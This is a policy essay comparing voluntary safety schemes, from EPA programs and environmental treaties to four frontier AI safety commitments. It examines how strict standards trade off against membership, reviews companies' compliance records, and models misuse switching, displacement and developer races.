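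The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between two awards from a program on indoor air quality in schools. They had the same kind of applicant, subject and reward, but different entry requirements. The easier Great Start Award had 54 members and the harder Leadership Award had 44. The difference is in the expected direction but small. If 98 school districts had each chosen an award by coin toss, the split would be at least this uneven more than a third of the time. Assuming districts of similar size, the harder award would also have protected children more overall if it improved the air in each district by at least 23 percent more than the easier one did.

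### Why better rewards did not bring more members

Coglianese and Nash attribute the pattern to the political risk to the agency. When the EPA rewards a company as an environmental leader, it puts its own reputation behind that company. If the company then has a serious accident, the agency may face hearings in Congress or lose the program's funding. The EPA can't observe everything a member does, so it protects itself by requiring applications, visiting members and keeping the right to expel them. It risks more criticism when it offers bigger rewards, so it demands more of members in return.

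Critics of Performance Track contributed to this. In 2005 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, opposed a plan to reduce members' monitoring and reporting. The next year the Environmental Integrity Project and 30 other groups asked the EPA not to expand the program until the agency could show that the public benefits justified looser oversight. The EPA relaxed one more rule in 2006, but gave members much less than it had first proposed.

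The rewards that remained were small. In 2004 the EPA estimated that two exemptions would save members a total of about $700,000 over three years, or less than $1,500 a year each. One exemption let facilities store hazardous waste for longer, but some managers told Coglianese and Nash that doing so would raise their risk of a spill. Critics had made it hard for the EPA to give even rewards that were worth little to the companies.

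Coglianese and Nash accept that a large enough reward would attract businesses even to a strict program, but they doubt that a government agency could offer such a reward. They predict that agency programs with substantial rewards will stay small. A liability shield would be worth far more to AI developers than lighter reporting requirements, but it would also attract more criticism, as Gabriel Weil's objections to the idea suggest. Insurers and corporate customers face less of this pressure because they spend their own money.

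### Deep treaties

States can also decline to join a treaty, and no higher authority can force those that join to comply. Treaty researchers ask whether "deeper" agreements attract fewer states.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, define a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Depth is similar to added safety in a certification scheme. The paper responds to scholars who had concluded that enforcement matters little because states usually comply with treaties even when enforcement is weak. Downs and colleagues compare this reasoning to judging a school orchestra by its wrong notes. An orchestra that stops rehearsing can still make few mistakes if it switches to easier music, and states can comply with almost any treaty that requires little of them.

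In one hypothetical example, two countries tax each other's imports at 100 percent. If both agree to cut the tariff by 5 percent, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to stop either from cheating. With a deeper cut, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. Similarly, the threat of expulsion limits how strict a voluntary scheme's standard can be.

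Downs and colleagues show that many weakly enforced treaties were shallow. The 1972 interim arms agreement froze the number of US and Soviet long-range missile launchers when the United States was not building any. Mediterranean countries agreed on a pollution plan by dropping all meaningful limits on dumping, and pollution increased. In world trade, by contrast, governments made deeper commitments and strengthened enforcement at the same time.

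Downs and colleagues present evidence about depth and enforcement, though other writers often cite their paper as showing that depth reduces membership. On membership, they only suggest that a small group of states with little temptation to cheat could set and enforce a deeper standard, which may be why many deep agreements have few members. They say they do not know whether states really have to choose between depth and breadth.

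### Agreements that enforce themselves

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett used two models to study which treaties can survive when members are free to leave. The first determines the number of members, the terms of the treaty and the behavior of outsiders together. The second is a repeated game in which countries must still want to carry out a punishment when the time comes. In both, a treaty does little better than no treaty when many countries share the resource.

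A later paper by Barrett, *A Theory of International Co-operation*, shows that the number of countries that can sustain full cooperation depends on the problem, and ranges from fewer than three to 200 or more. But full cooperation will include almost every country only when the gains from it are small.

A simplified game with invented numbers gives the same pattern. Ten countries can each cut pollution at a cost of 10, and every cut benefits all ten countries equally. Treaty members cut only if doing so benefits them as a group.

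| | Each cut is worth 1.1 to every country | Each cut is worth 4 to every country |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that join | 10 | 3 |
| Total gain from the treaty | 10 | 90 |
| Total gain if all ten cut | 10 | 300 |

In the first case, all ten countries stay, because if one left, the other nine would each get 9.9 for a cost of 10 and would stop cutting. In the second, three members are enough to make cutting worthwhile. A fourth country would gain 6 by joining and 12 by staying out, so it doesn't join.

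The treaty with three members achieves nine times as much as the treaty that everyone joins, although it leaves most of the possible gain unrealized. Full membership may therefore mean only that there was little to gain. The number of members a treaty needs to take effect also affects how many join. In the second case, requiring all ten countries to join before the treaty took effect would give each a reason to join, provided that the members really would abandon it if any country stayed out.

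### A test on 211 treaties

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested the supposed trade-off on 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. They recorded whether each had certain features and counted the countries that had ratified it by 2006, which ranged from 1 to 180. They adjusted for each treaty's subject and how long it had been open. The table compares treaties that have a feature with similar treaties that lack it.

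| Feature | Ratifications |
|---|---|
| Numerical targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | No detectable difference |
| Enforcement | No detectable difference |
| Dispute settlement | 29% more |
| Technical or financial help for any member | 79% more |
| Help for developing countries only | About 7.5 times as many |
| A secretariat of its own | 34% fewer |

Bernauer and colleagues conclude that governments "do not necessarily have to water down" treaties to attract members. Their results support this for monitoring and enforcement but not for the level of the requirements, since numerical targets did reduce membership. In their data, 170 countries ratified the UN's framework convention on climate change, which set no numerical targets, and 109 ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which did. However, the protocol was newer, so countries had less time to join it.

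The result on enforcement is weaker than it looks because the study records only whether a treaty has an enforcement provision, and Bernauer and colleagues accept that most of these provisions may exist in name only. States have no reason to fear penalties that nobody will apply. Negotiators may also soften a treaty in advance to attract members, and the hardest problems may never produce a treaty. Both would make depth seem less of an obstacle to participation than it is.

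Bernauer and colleagues disagree with Downs and colleagues about the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which has numerical targets, monitoring and enforcement, and which 164 countries had ratified. Bernauer and colleagues see it as a treaty that combines demanding terms with wide membership, and they attribute the combination largely to its fund for developing countries. Downs and colleagues consider it shallow, because most of the cuts came before ratification and polluters were ready to make them anyway. If they are right, its wide membership is what a trade-off between depth and participation would predict. Numerical targets indicate how precise a treaty is, but Bernauer and colleagues did not measure how far the treaty changed what states did.

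Two of the four researchers, Spilker and Koubi, reached a different result in another study. They followed the decisions of 162 countries on 220 environmental treaties between 1950 and 2000 and found that "hard" treaties, broadly those with more binding terms, deterred ratification. Countries were also less likely to ratify when their constitutions required a legislative supermajority. The two studies cover similar treaties, so the result seems to depend on how researchers measure a treaty's demands.

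The trade-off may also depend on whether every member has to meet the same standard. Bernauer and colleagues cite a model by Michael Gilligan in which the trade-off disappears when members can set their policies at different levels.

The large effect of assistance is the hardest result to apply to AI. Governments tend to offer help in treaties that they want nearly every country to join, so the help may explain only part of the effect. The effect was greatest among the poorest countries, and most frontier developers are rich. Help might matter more to a smaller developer that could not otherwise pay for the security or testing that a strict scheme requires.

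## Who signed which AI safety scheme, and what each one asked

Since 2023, governments have asked frontier AI developers to join four main voluntary safety schemes: commitments to the White House (2023), the Frontier AI Safety Commitments announced at a summit in Seoul (2024), the safety and security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), and the White House accord of September 2026. None of them issues a certificate, but each has a standard and a list of members, so they can be compared as researchers have compared EPA programs and treaties, though on a much smaller scale.

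### Four schemes in order of strictness

The oldest scheme, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), is also the laxest. It lists eight promises by companies, including to test their models for dangerous uses with the help of outside experts, protect model weights (the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run the model), reward people who report flaws, and publish reports on what new models can do. The document assigns nobody to check these promises and sets no penalty for breaking them. In its first version, any promise that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than everything then on the market, so a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders had promised little about its own. The White House presented the commitments as a stopgap until regulation arrived.

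The Seoul commitments include all eight of these promises and go further. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company had to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and explain how the company will stay below them. If the company cannot stay below them, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all." Each company sets its own thresholds and only has to explain how, "if at all," outsiders are involved in checking them, and the text contains no penalty for breaking the commitments.

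The 2026 accord focuses on checking and has four layers of control, according to the text quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. A company monitors its own models for abilities such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator each test whether the monitoring works. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed. None of the four layers obliges a company to stop developing a model. The accord also names no common auditor and sets no common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, although the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding," according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, but it adds no legal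 requirements.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains the strictest of the four standards. It applies only to the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what EU law calls systemic risk. A signatory must assess each model against measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. It may go ahead with a model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, and by the time of release it must give the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the company looked for a qualified evaluator and could not find one (*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Qualified evaluators are scarce, so companies may use the second exemption often.

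The EU chapter requires the most on all three parts of stringency, and the 2023 commitments require the least. The Seoul scheme requires more of a company's conduct while the accord requires more checking, so neither is clearly stricter overall.

| Scheme | What it requires | Who checks | After a breach | Who signed | Frontier developers missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | Eight general promises on testing, security and public reporting | Nobody | Nothing | 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon | xAI, Mistral, all Chinese developers |
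| Seoul commitments (2024) | The same promises, plus a published framework with thresholds and a promise to stop | Nobody, unless the company invites someone | Nothing | 20 companies, including the six above, xAI, Nvidia, Mistral and Zhipu | Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek |
| White House accord (2026) | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | An auditor or evaluator that the company brings in | Nothing | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, all Chinese developers |
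| EU safety and security chapter (2025) | Measurable risk tiers, a decision on acceptable risk, security measures and a report on each model | The AI Office, and outside evaluators with exemptions | Possible fines under the EU's AI Act | 22 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and xAI | Meta, Nvidia, all Chinese developers |

"Nothing" in the table means that the scheme itself sets no consequences. A company that broke a public promise could still face bad publicity or a lawsuit for misleading customers.

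### Who signed the EU code and who refused

The European Commission announced about 26 signatories to its code of practice for general-purpose AI on August 1, 2025, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. By September 2026, the list in the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 21 companies that accepted the whole code, plus xAI, which accepted only one of its three chapters. The Commission's page does not explain why the list is shorter.

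Most of these companies matter little to catastrophic risk. Perhaps seven of the 22 train models near the frontier. The signatories include ServiceNow, which sells business software, and Fastweb, an Italian telecom company. The safety chapter's duties apply only to makers of the most advanced models, so it commits many signatories to nothing.

In return, a signatory can prove that it complies with the AI Act by following the code. The Commission says this involves less paperwork and gives more legal certainty than proving it another way. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, also reported that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny from regulators and smaller fines. The act binds a company whether or not it signs. As TechInformed explained when the first list came out, a company that refuses the code must show compliance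 another way.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code, saying that the code restricts innovation and that Europe was heading down the wrong path on AI. A year later, Meta signed the White House accord, which no regulator enforces.

xAI gave more specific reasons. It said it supported AI safety and would sign the safety and security chapter, but called other parts of the act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an "over-reach," according to Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code*. The other chapters deal with transparency and copyright, so xAI objected to requirements that have little to do with catastrophe. Because the Commission let companies sign the chapters separately, xAI signed the one that matters most here. This is a counterexample to the earlier case for bundling popular and unpopular requirements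 into one certificate, because a bundle can also lose a developer over a requirement that does nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

Chinese developers have joined only the Seoul scheme. Zhipu was among the first 16 signatories, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. MLex (2025) called the additions shortly before the French summit a significant increase in Chinese companies. By December 2025 none of the three had published the framework it had promised, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have signed none of the four schemes.

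Strictness alone does not explain which schemes Chinese companies signed. The two White House schemes grew out of American politics, and the 2026 accord came with Trump's remark that whoever wins super intelligence "wins." A Chinese company had no obvious way into either, however lax the terms. The EU code is a better test of whether strict terms deter them, because any company that provides general-purpose models may sign it. Chinese companies that offer models in Europe have either chosen to deal with the law without the code or not yet decided how to deal with it.

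### How well companies kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on the 2023 commitments. The researchers split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no items and gave each company a point for every item it had met, judging by its own public documents up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-item pairs, agreed on 76 percent and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors. The 16 companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, and Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, scored lowest at 13 percent.

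Companies did best on the promises that were easiest to keep. All 16 got the point for reporting what their models can do, which also advertises the models. All 16 got a point for joining an information-sharing forum, because they all belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium. Fourteen got full marks for labeling AI-generated pictures and sound, in many cases because they made no models that produce either.

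The items that would have required new work went largely unmet. Only Anthropic disclosed a program for catching insiders who might steal or leak a model, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public safety information with the US government. On protecting model weights, the promise most relevant to catastrophe, eleven companies scored zero and the average was 17 percent. (The paper's results section puts it at 22.9 percent, but that cannot be right. Five companies scored above zero and none of them met more than two of the three items, so the average could not have exceeded 21 percent.)

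A zero here means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company with excellent security might choose not to describe it, and only one of the eight promises was to publish. The low security scores are therefore weaker evidence of broken promises than they look, although five companies did disclose something without revealing their defenses.

Companies that signed later also scored lower on average. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early group's way of doing business already fit the commitments. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. Those six are the July signatories without Inflection, so this comparison largely repeats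 the first.

If the early signers scored well because they were already careful, signing did little to improve safety. The study has no scores from before July 2023, so it cannot show how much the companies changed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a progress report soon after signing, partly to make such a comparison possible.

The Seoul scheme is easier to check because it asked signatories to publish a safety policy. In its latest count, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR found that 12 of the 20 signatories had done so by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Of the other eight, IBM had summarized its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the three Chinese companies had published nothing that METR counted.

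Three of those 12 companies, Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had policies before the Seoul summit. The other nine wrote theirs afterwards. Several of the nine might have done so anyway because their rivals had, but nine new policies is a better result than any on record for the 2023 commitments.

Publishing a policy is an easy standard to meet, though. According to METR, nine of the 12 policies set out when the company would halt the release of a model, and eight set out when it would halt development. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 have both. The Seoul text promises not to develop or deploy a model whose risks are too high, so on a strict reading only these six, 30 percent of the signatories, had written down what they agreed to. The 12 include Cohere's policy, which deals with malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory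 or insecure output, but hardly addresses the kind of harm the commitments were meant to prevent.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the same 12 companies' policies and found them too vague for a reader to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its commitments. A company that adopted all of its rivals' best practices would earn only a little over half of the available points, but about three times the median score. The standard could therefore be much higher and still require only practices that at least one company already follows.

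### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first of these policies and one of the most demanding. The version that METR quotes set capability thresholds, such as a model's ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use biological weapons. Each threshold required certain safeguards, and Anthropic promised to halt development if they were not ready. But even this version allowed that Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

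In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. Under version 3.0, it no longer promised to halt for lack of safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new version relies more on safety roadmaps and risk reports. By June, METR's *Published company policies* listed version 3.1.

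According to the headline, the company made the change to avoid slowing down. There is also a serious safety argument for it. If the most careful developer stops while others continue, the frontier moves to companies with weaker safeguards, and the careful developer loses the revenue and staff it needs for safety research. A pause by one company could then leave the world no safer, or even less safe. This is a clear case of displacement, as expected from the earlier discussion of competition between labs.

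Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its report *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The objection is strong because the promise now lapses when the race is closest, which is when a developer is most likely to release a dangerous model. Anthropic also judges its own lead. Under the old policy, unless Anthropic used the exception, an outsider only had to check whether the model had passed the threshold and whether the safeguards existed. Checking the new promise also requires knowing how far ahead Anthropic is, and rivals keep their best unreleased models secret.

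No scheme prevented the change. The Seoul text makes no exception for competition, but it allows that a company's approach "may evolve" as long as the company publicly explains why. All 12 of the policies METR studied also include a procedure for updating them. Signing such a scheme therefore commits a developer only until it next revises its policy, and the revision won't show in the scheme's list of members.

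A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, which may encourage them to promise less. Breaking an ambitious promise used to risk only embarrassment, but it can now violate the law. Any developer's lawyers would notice this, though it is unclear whether it affected Anthropic's decision.

Anthropic lowered its standard, but in the same year it gave METR much deeper access to check its work. For catastrophic risk, this is probably a bad trade if it is permanent. An evaluator inside the company can warn that a model is dangerous, but the company has kept the right to continue. If evaluators publish what they find, however, customers and legislators could put more pressure on the company than its own promise did.

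### Strictness and membership across the four schemes

The membership totals do not fit a simple trade-off between strictness and participation. The EU safety chapter, the strictest scheme, has the most members, with 22, followed by Seoul with 20, the 2023 commitments with 16 and the accord with six. But many of those members pose little risk. A rough list of important developers might contain OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Mistral, Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Of these twelve, seven signed the 2023 commitments, ten Seoul, six the accord and seven the EU safety chapter. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all four.

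The comparison between Seoul and the EU chapter is the most useful one, since both deal with severe risks and both were open to companies from many countries. Meta, Nvidia and Zhipu signed the laxer Seoul commitments but not the stricter EU chapter, which is the direction the green-clubs model predicts. The loss is smaller than it seems, because Zhipu had not published the framework that Seoul required. Mistral had not published one either, but it signed the EU chapter, which requires a framework and gives a regulator the right to see it. If a Mistral model ever counts as posing systemic risk, the EU chapter could lead Mistral to do more than Seoul did.

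Little of this helps predict what would happen if a voluntary scheme in the United States became as strict as the EU chapter. European law already binds every company that offers a general-purpose model there, so a company that signs gives up much less than it would if the alternative were no rules. Its participation constraint depends on how the code compares with other ways of obeying the same law. Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That is an overstatement, since Meta refused and still operates in Europe, but companies did face pressure. A developer might sign the EU chapter and turn down identical terms from a private certifier.

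The schemes also differ in their sponsor, their year and the companies they approached. Microsoft's and Amazon's absence from the accord, for example, isn't evidence that it was strict, because both accepted the much stricter EU chapter. With so few developers, one company's decision can change the comparison. If Meta had signed the EU code, the strict scheme would have kept eight of the ten Seoul signatories on the list.

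In both schemes that researchers have scored, companies met the easy requirements far more often than the demanding ones, and no company lost anything by failing. Downs and colleagues made a similar point about treaties. The EU chapter is the first of the four under which a company could be fined for falling short of what it signed, so its enforcement record will be the first real test of whether frontier developers keep a strict promise once keeping it becomes burdensome.

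## Which level of strictness protects most against catastrophe

The membership lists show who signed each AI scheme, but the schemes differ in too many ways for us to tell from them how strict the next one should be. An example with invented numbers lets us change one assumption at a time.

### Five developers and three standards

Suppose five developers, A to E, account for all catastrophic risk. Each accepts compliance costs up to some limit in return for the benefits of membership. The sponsor can choose one of three standards. The lax standard costs a member 1 and cuts its risk by 10 percent, the middle one costs 5 and cuts it by 40 percent, and the strict one costs 8 and cuts it by 80 percent.

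| Developer | Share of total risk | Highest cost it accepts | Joins at lax (1)? | Joins at middle (5)? | Joins at strict (8)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | 25% | 6 | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | 20% | 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| D | 12% | 3 | Yes | No | No |
| E | 8% | 1 | Yes | No | No |
| **Total risk removed** | | | **10%** | **32%** | **28%** |

The middle standard keeps the three developers that hold 80 percent of the risk and cuts their risk by 40 percent, which removes 32 percent of the total. The strict standard keeps only A but removes almost as much. The 1 percent rule from the green-clubs model is little help here because participation drops by a whole developer at a time. If safety rose evenly with cost between 5 and 8, a standard costing 6 would lose C and still remove 32 percent of the total risk.

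The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows the share of total risk that each standard removes.

| Assumption | Lax | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10% | 32% | 28% |
| Limits reversed, so that A accepts only 1 and E accepts 8 | 10% | 16% | 6% |
| The middle standard cuts a member's risk by 15% instead of 40% | 10% | 12% | 28% |
| The strict standard drives a third of A's activity to non-members | 10% | 32% | 19% |

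Reversing the limits changes which developers join each scheme, but not how many. The strict scheme still has one member, but that member is now the lowest-risk developer, so the scheme protects less against catastrophe than the lax one. This case is plausible because a developer with poor safeguards has to change the most to meet a standard, and so would pay the most.

The middle standard protects more than the strict one only if it cuts a member's risk by more than 35 percent. Some safeguards probably cut it by less. Security measures that would stop an amateur from stealing a model may do almost nothing against a hostile state, and a half-finished test for dangerous abilities may miss the ability that matters. If risk falls sharply only when standards are near their strictest, a scheme with one strict member can protect more than one with three moderate members.

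### When activity moves to outsiders

A strict standard may slow A's releases and make its models refuse more requests, so some customers, staff and research projects may move to developers outside the scheme. If a third of A's activity moves and is as risky there as it was at A before the standard, the standard covers only the remaining two-thirds, and its 28 percent reduction in risk falls to 19 percent.

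Outsiders could also be more careless than A was before it joined. If the same activity is twice as risky when they do it, the strict standard removes only 7 percent of the total risk. At about 2.6 times as risky, it removes none, and above that it increases the total risk.

Activity can also move from B to A. If certification persuaded a third of B's customers to switch, the strict standard would remove 35 percent, more than the middle one. Banks and governments might well switch this way, but people with something to hide would not.

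There seem to be no hard data on this kind of movement between AI developers. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of dilemmas for testing AI systems, contains a written scenario in which the heads of safety at two rival labs negotiate a joint standard against abuse. If both enforce it, both lose some lucrative but risky customers. If only one does, most of the high-paying borderline and malicious users go to the other. In the scenario, the lax lab also benefits when the strict lab blocks bad actors, but that benefit would be small if most of them simply changed labs. The scenario illustrates the worry clearly but gives no evidence of how large the effect would be, so the one-third figure in the example is a guess.

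### Risks that add up and risks that switch

The totals so far add up the risk at each developer, which is a suitable way to count the risk of losing control of a model. If A and B each have a model that could escape human control, those are two separate dangers. Better safeguards at A remove one of them whatever B does, so a strict scheme helps even if it has only one member.

Misuse works differently because a malicious user chooses which model to use. Someone planning a biological attack who is refused by developer A's model can try B's, then C's, and will end up with the least protected model that is capable enough. Only safeguards that every developer has in place therefore reduce this risk. In the example, the lax standard still removes 10 percent of it because all five developers meet that standard, while the middle and strict standards remove nothing. Theft works the same way, since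 a spy who wants a frontier model can target the company with the worst security.

If half of total catastrophic risk comes from misuse that switches freely, the lax standard removes 10 percent of the total, and the other two remove 16 and 14 percent. The lax standard removes the most only when switchable risk makes up more than about 69 percent of the total.

Some blocked users will give up rather than try again, some will lack the skill to judge which model is good enough, and some will leave traces that lead to their arrest. Considering misuse alone, the middle standard protects better than the lax one if more than 31 percent of the users it blocks give up, and the strict standard protects better than the lax one if more than 36 percent do. Amateurs may well give up that often, but well-funded terrorist groups and states, which are the most able to cause a catastrophe, would not.

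### How far outsiders lag behind

Switching also requires somewhere to go. If outsiders' models are much weaker, a safeguard at the leading developers holds until the outsiders catch up.

The best evidence concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They are also the worst case for a certification scheme, because users can remove the guardrails, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes, and the developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it. From January to late May 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to the research institute Epoch AI.

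Epoch measured how far open models lag by taking the best open model on each day and finding the last date when the world's best model was not significantly better. The lag grows to six months if the open model has to score strictly higher than the model it is catching. Both estimates may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and closed labs do not always release their best models.

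Suppose a new dangerous ability appears in members' models, outsiders acquire it four months later, and attempts at misuse are spread evenly over time. Members' safeguards then matter for a third of the first year. In that year, the strict standard removes 27 percent of the misuse risk, the middle standard 13 percent and the lax standard 10 percent. Over two years, the figures are 13, 7 and 10 percent. The strict standard does well only if B, C, D and E are all four months behind A. If B is one month behind, the strict standard removes 7 percent of the risk in the first year, less than the lax standard.

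The lag appears to be somewhat longer for hacking. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, an open model that Zhipu released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier on short cyber tasks and one from about seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. AISI's earlier internal tests had put the lag at six to ten months, so the lag is narrowing. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag for Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months.

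However, an attacker doesn't always need the newest model. According to the same Epoch page, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, published but not yet sent to users, into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Stricter safeguards at the leading developers do little to stop a determined attacker from using abilities that open models already have. They matter only until outsiders gain the same abilities.

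The lag is most useful if people spend it preparing. Software companies can patch their products, and laboratories that make DNA to order can tighten their checks on customers. Open models help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's agents. A critic quoted in the article says attackers adapt faster, since a criminal gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. A voluntary White House framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models reportedly leaves out open models, which limits what it can do about switchable risk, however strict its reviews.

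### Races between developers

The five developers' limits were fixed, but what a developer will accept depends on what its rivals are doing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety, wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

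A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" toward rivals. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses

*s* = *μ*/(*en*), or full safety if this is above 1

so safety falls as teams become more numerous or more hostile. It rises with *μ*, because cutting corners gains a team less when differences in capability are large. The table applies the model's formulas to a maximum capability of 1.

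| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | If each knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams nearly always makes disaster more likely, except when *μ* is high and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At a *μ* of 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

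Armstrong and colleagues do not work out what happens when only some teams commit to a standard, but their assumptions are enough to calculate it. Suppose enmity is 1, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and members of a scheme publicly commit to full safety.

| Who joins | Disaster with two teams | Disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 80% |
| One team | 12% | 75% |
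| All but one | 12% | 23% |
| Everyone | 0% | 0% |

With two teams, a single strict member leads the outsider to raise its own safety from 0.5 to 0.82, because the outsider no longer has to gamble to win. The member's expected payoff also rises, from 0.25 to 0.33, so a credible certificate would be worth having here even without a reward.

With five teams, the lone strict member practically drops out of the race. The other four still compete with each other, so they raise their safety only from 0.2 to 0.25. The member's expected payoff falls from 0.04 to almost nothing. If all five joined, each would expect a payoff of 0.2, five times their payoff in the race, but the last team to decide would get 0.36 by staying out. This is the free-riding problem again, and it makes an exemption or reward for members more important as the number of rivals grows.

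A large lead also makes it easier to accept strict standards. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team chooses a level of safety equal to its lead divided by its enmity. Anthropic's revised promise, which holds only while the company is well ahead, follows the same reasoning. A strict scheme is therefore likely to keep a leader that is comfortably ahead and to lose it when a rival catches up.

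The model ends when one firm wins the race, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Frontier developers release one AI system after another and can all cause harm at once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with no end point. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a full pause to top speed, while safety research advances at its own steady pace. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms face a chance of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. If that danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, they keep to the pace of safety research, even without government intervention. At levels in between, both outcomes are stable.

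Holding back is more profitable for firms only when the danger is large. In the simplest case, the danger is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. If racing together would raise both firms' profits by about 20 percent a year, and safety research moves at half of top speed, they are jointly better off holding back only if racing carries at least roughly a 10 percent chance of disaster each year. The firms would tolerate a danger that no government should because they count only their own lost profits.

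A certification scheme can help most when developers think the danger is moderate and would hold back if each expected the other to. The standard can then be strict without large rewards, because the scheme mainly has to make that expectation credible. If developers think the danger is low, the same standard would need a reward large enough to compensate them for slowing down.

Simple race games give similar results. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game in which an unsafe move always wins more in a single round but raises the chance that the eventual winner suffers a setback. The paper reconstructs a simulation of the game by Domingos and Han, in which the most common strategy depends on the maximum risk of a setback. At 10 percent, it is to play unsafe throughout; at 60 percent, to start unsafe and then copy the opponent; and at 90 percent, to start safe and then copy. In *Falling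 Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players also responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose unsafe moves more often. If companies behave like these players, the developers that refuse a strict standard will tend to be those taking the most risks, which pushes the five-developer example toward the reversed limits.

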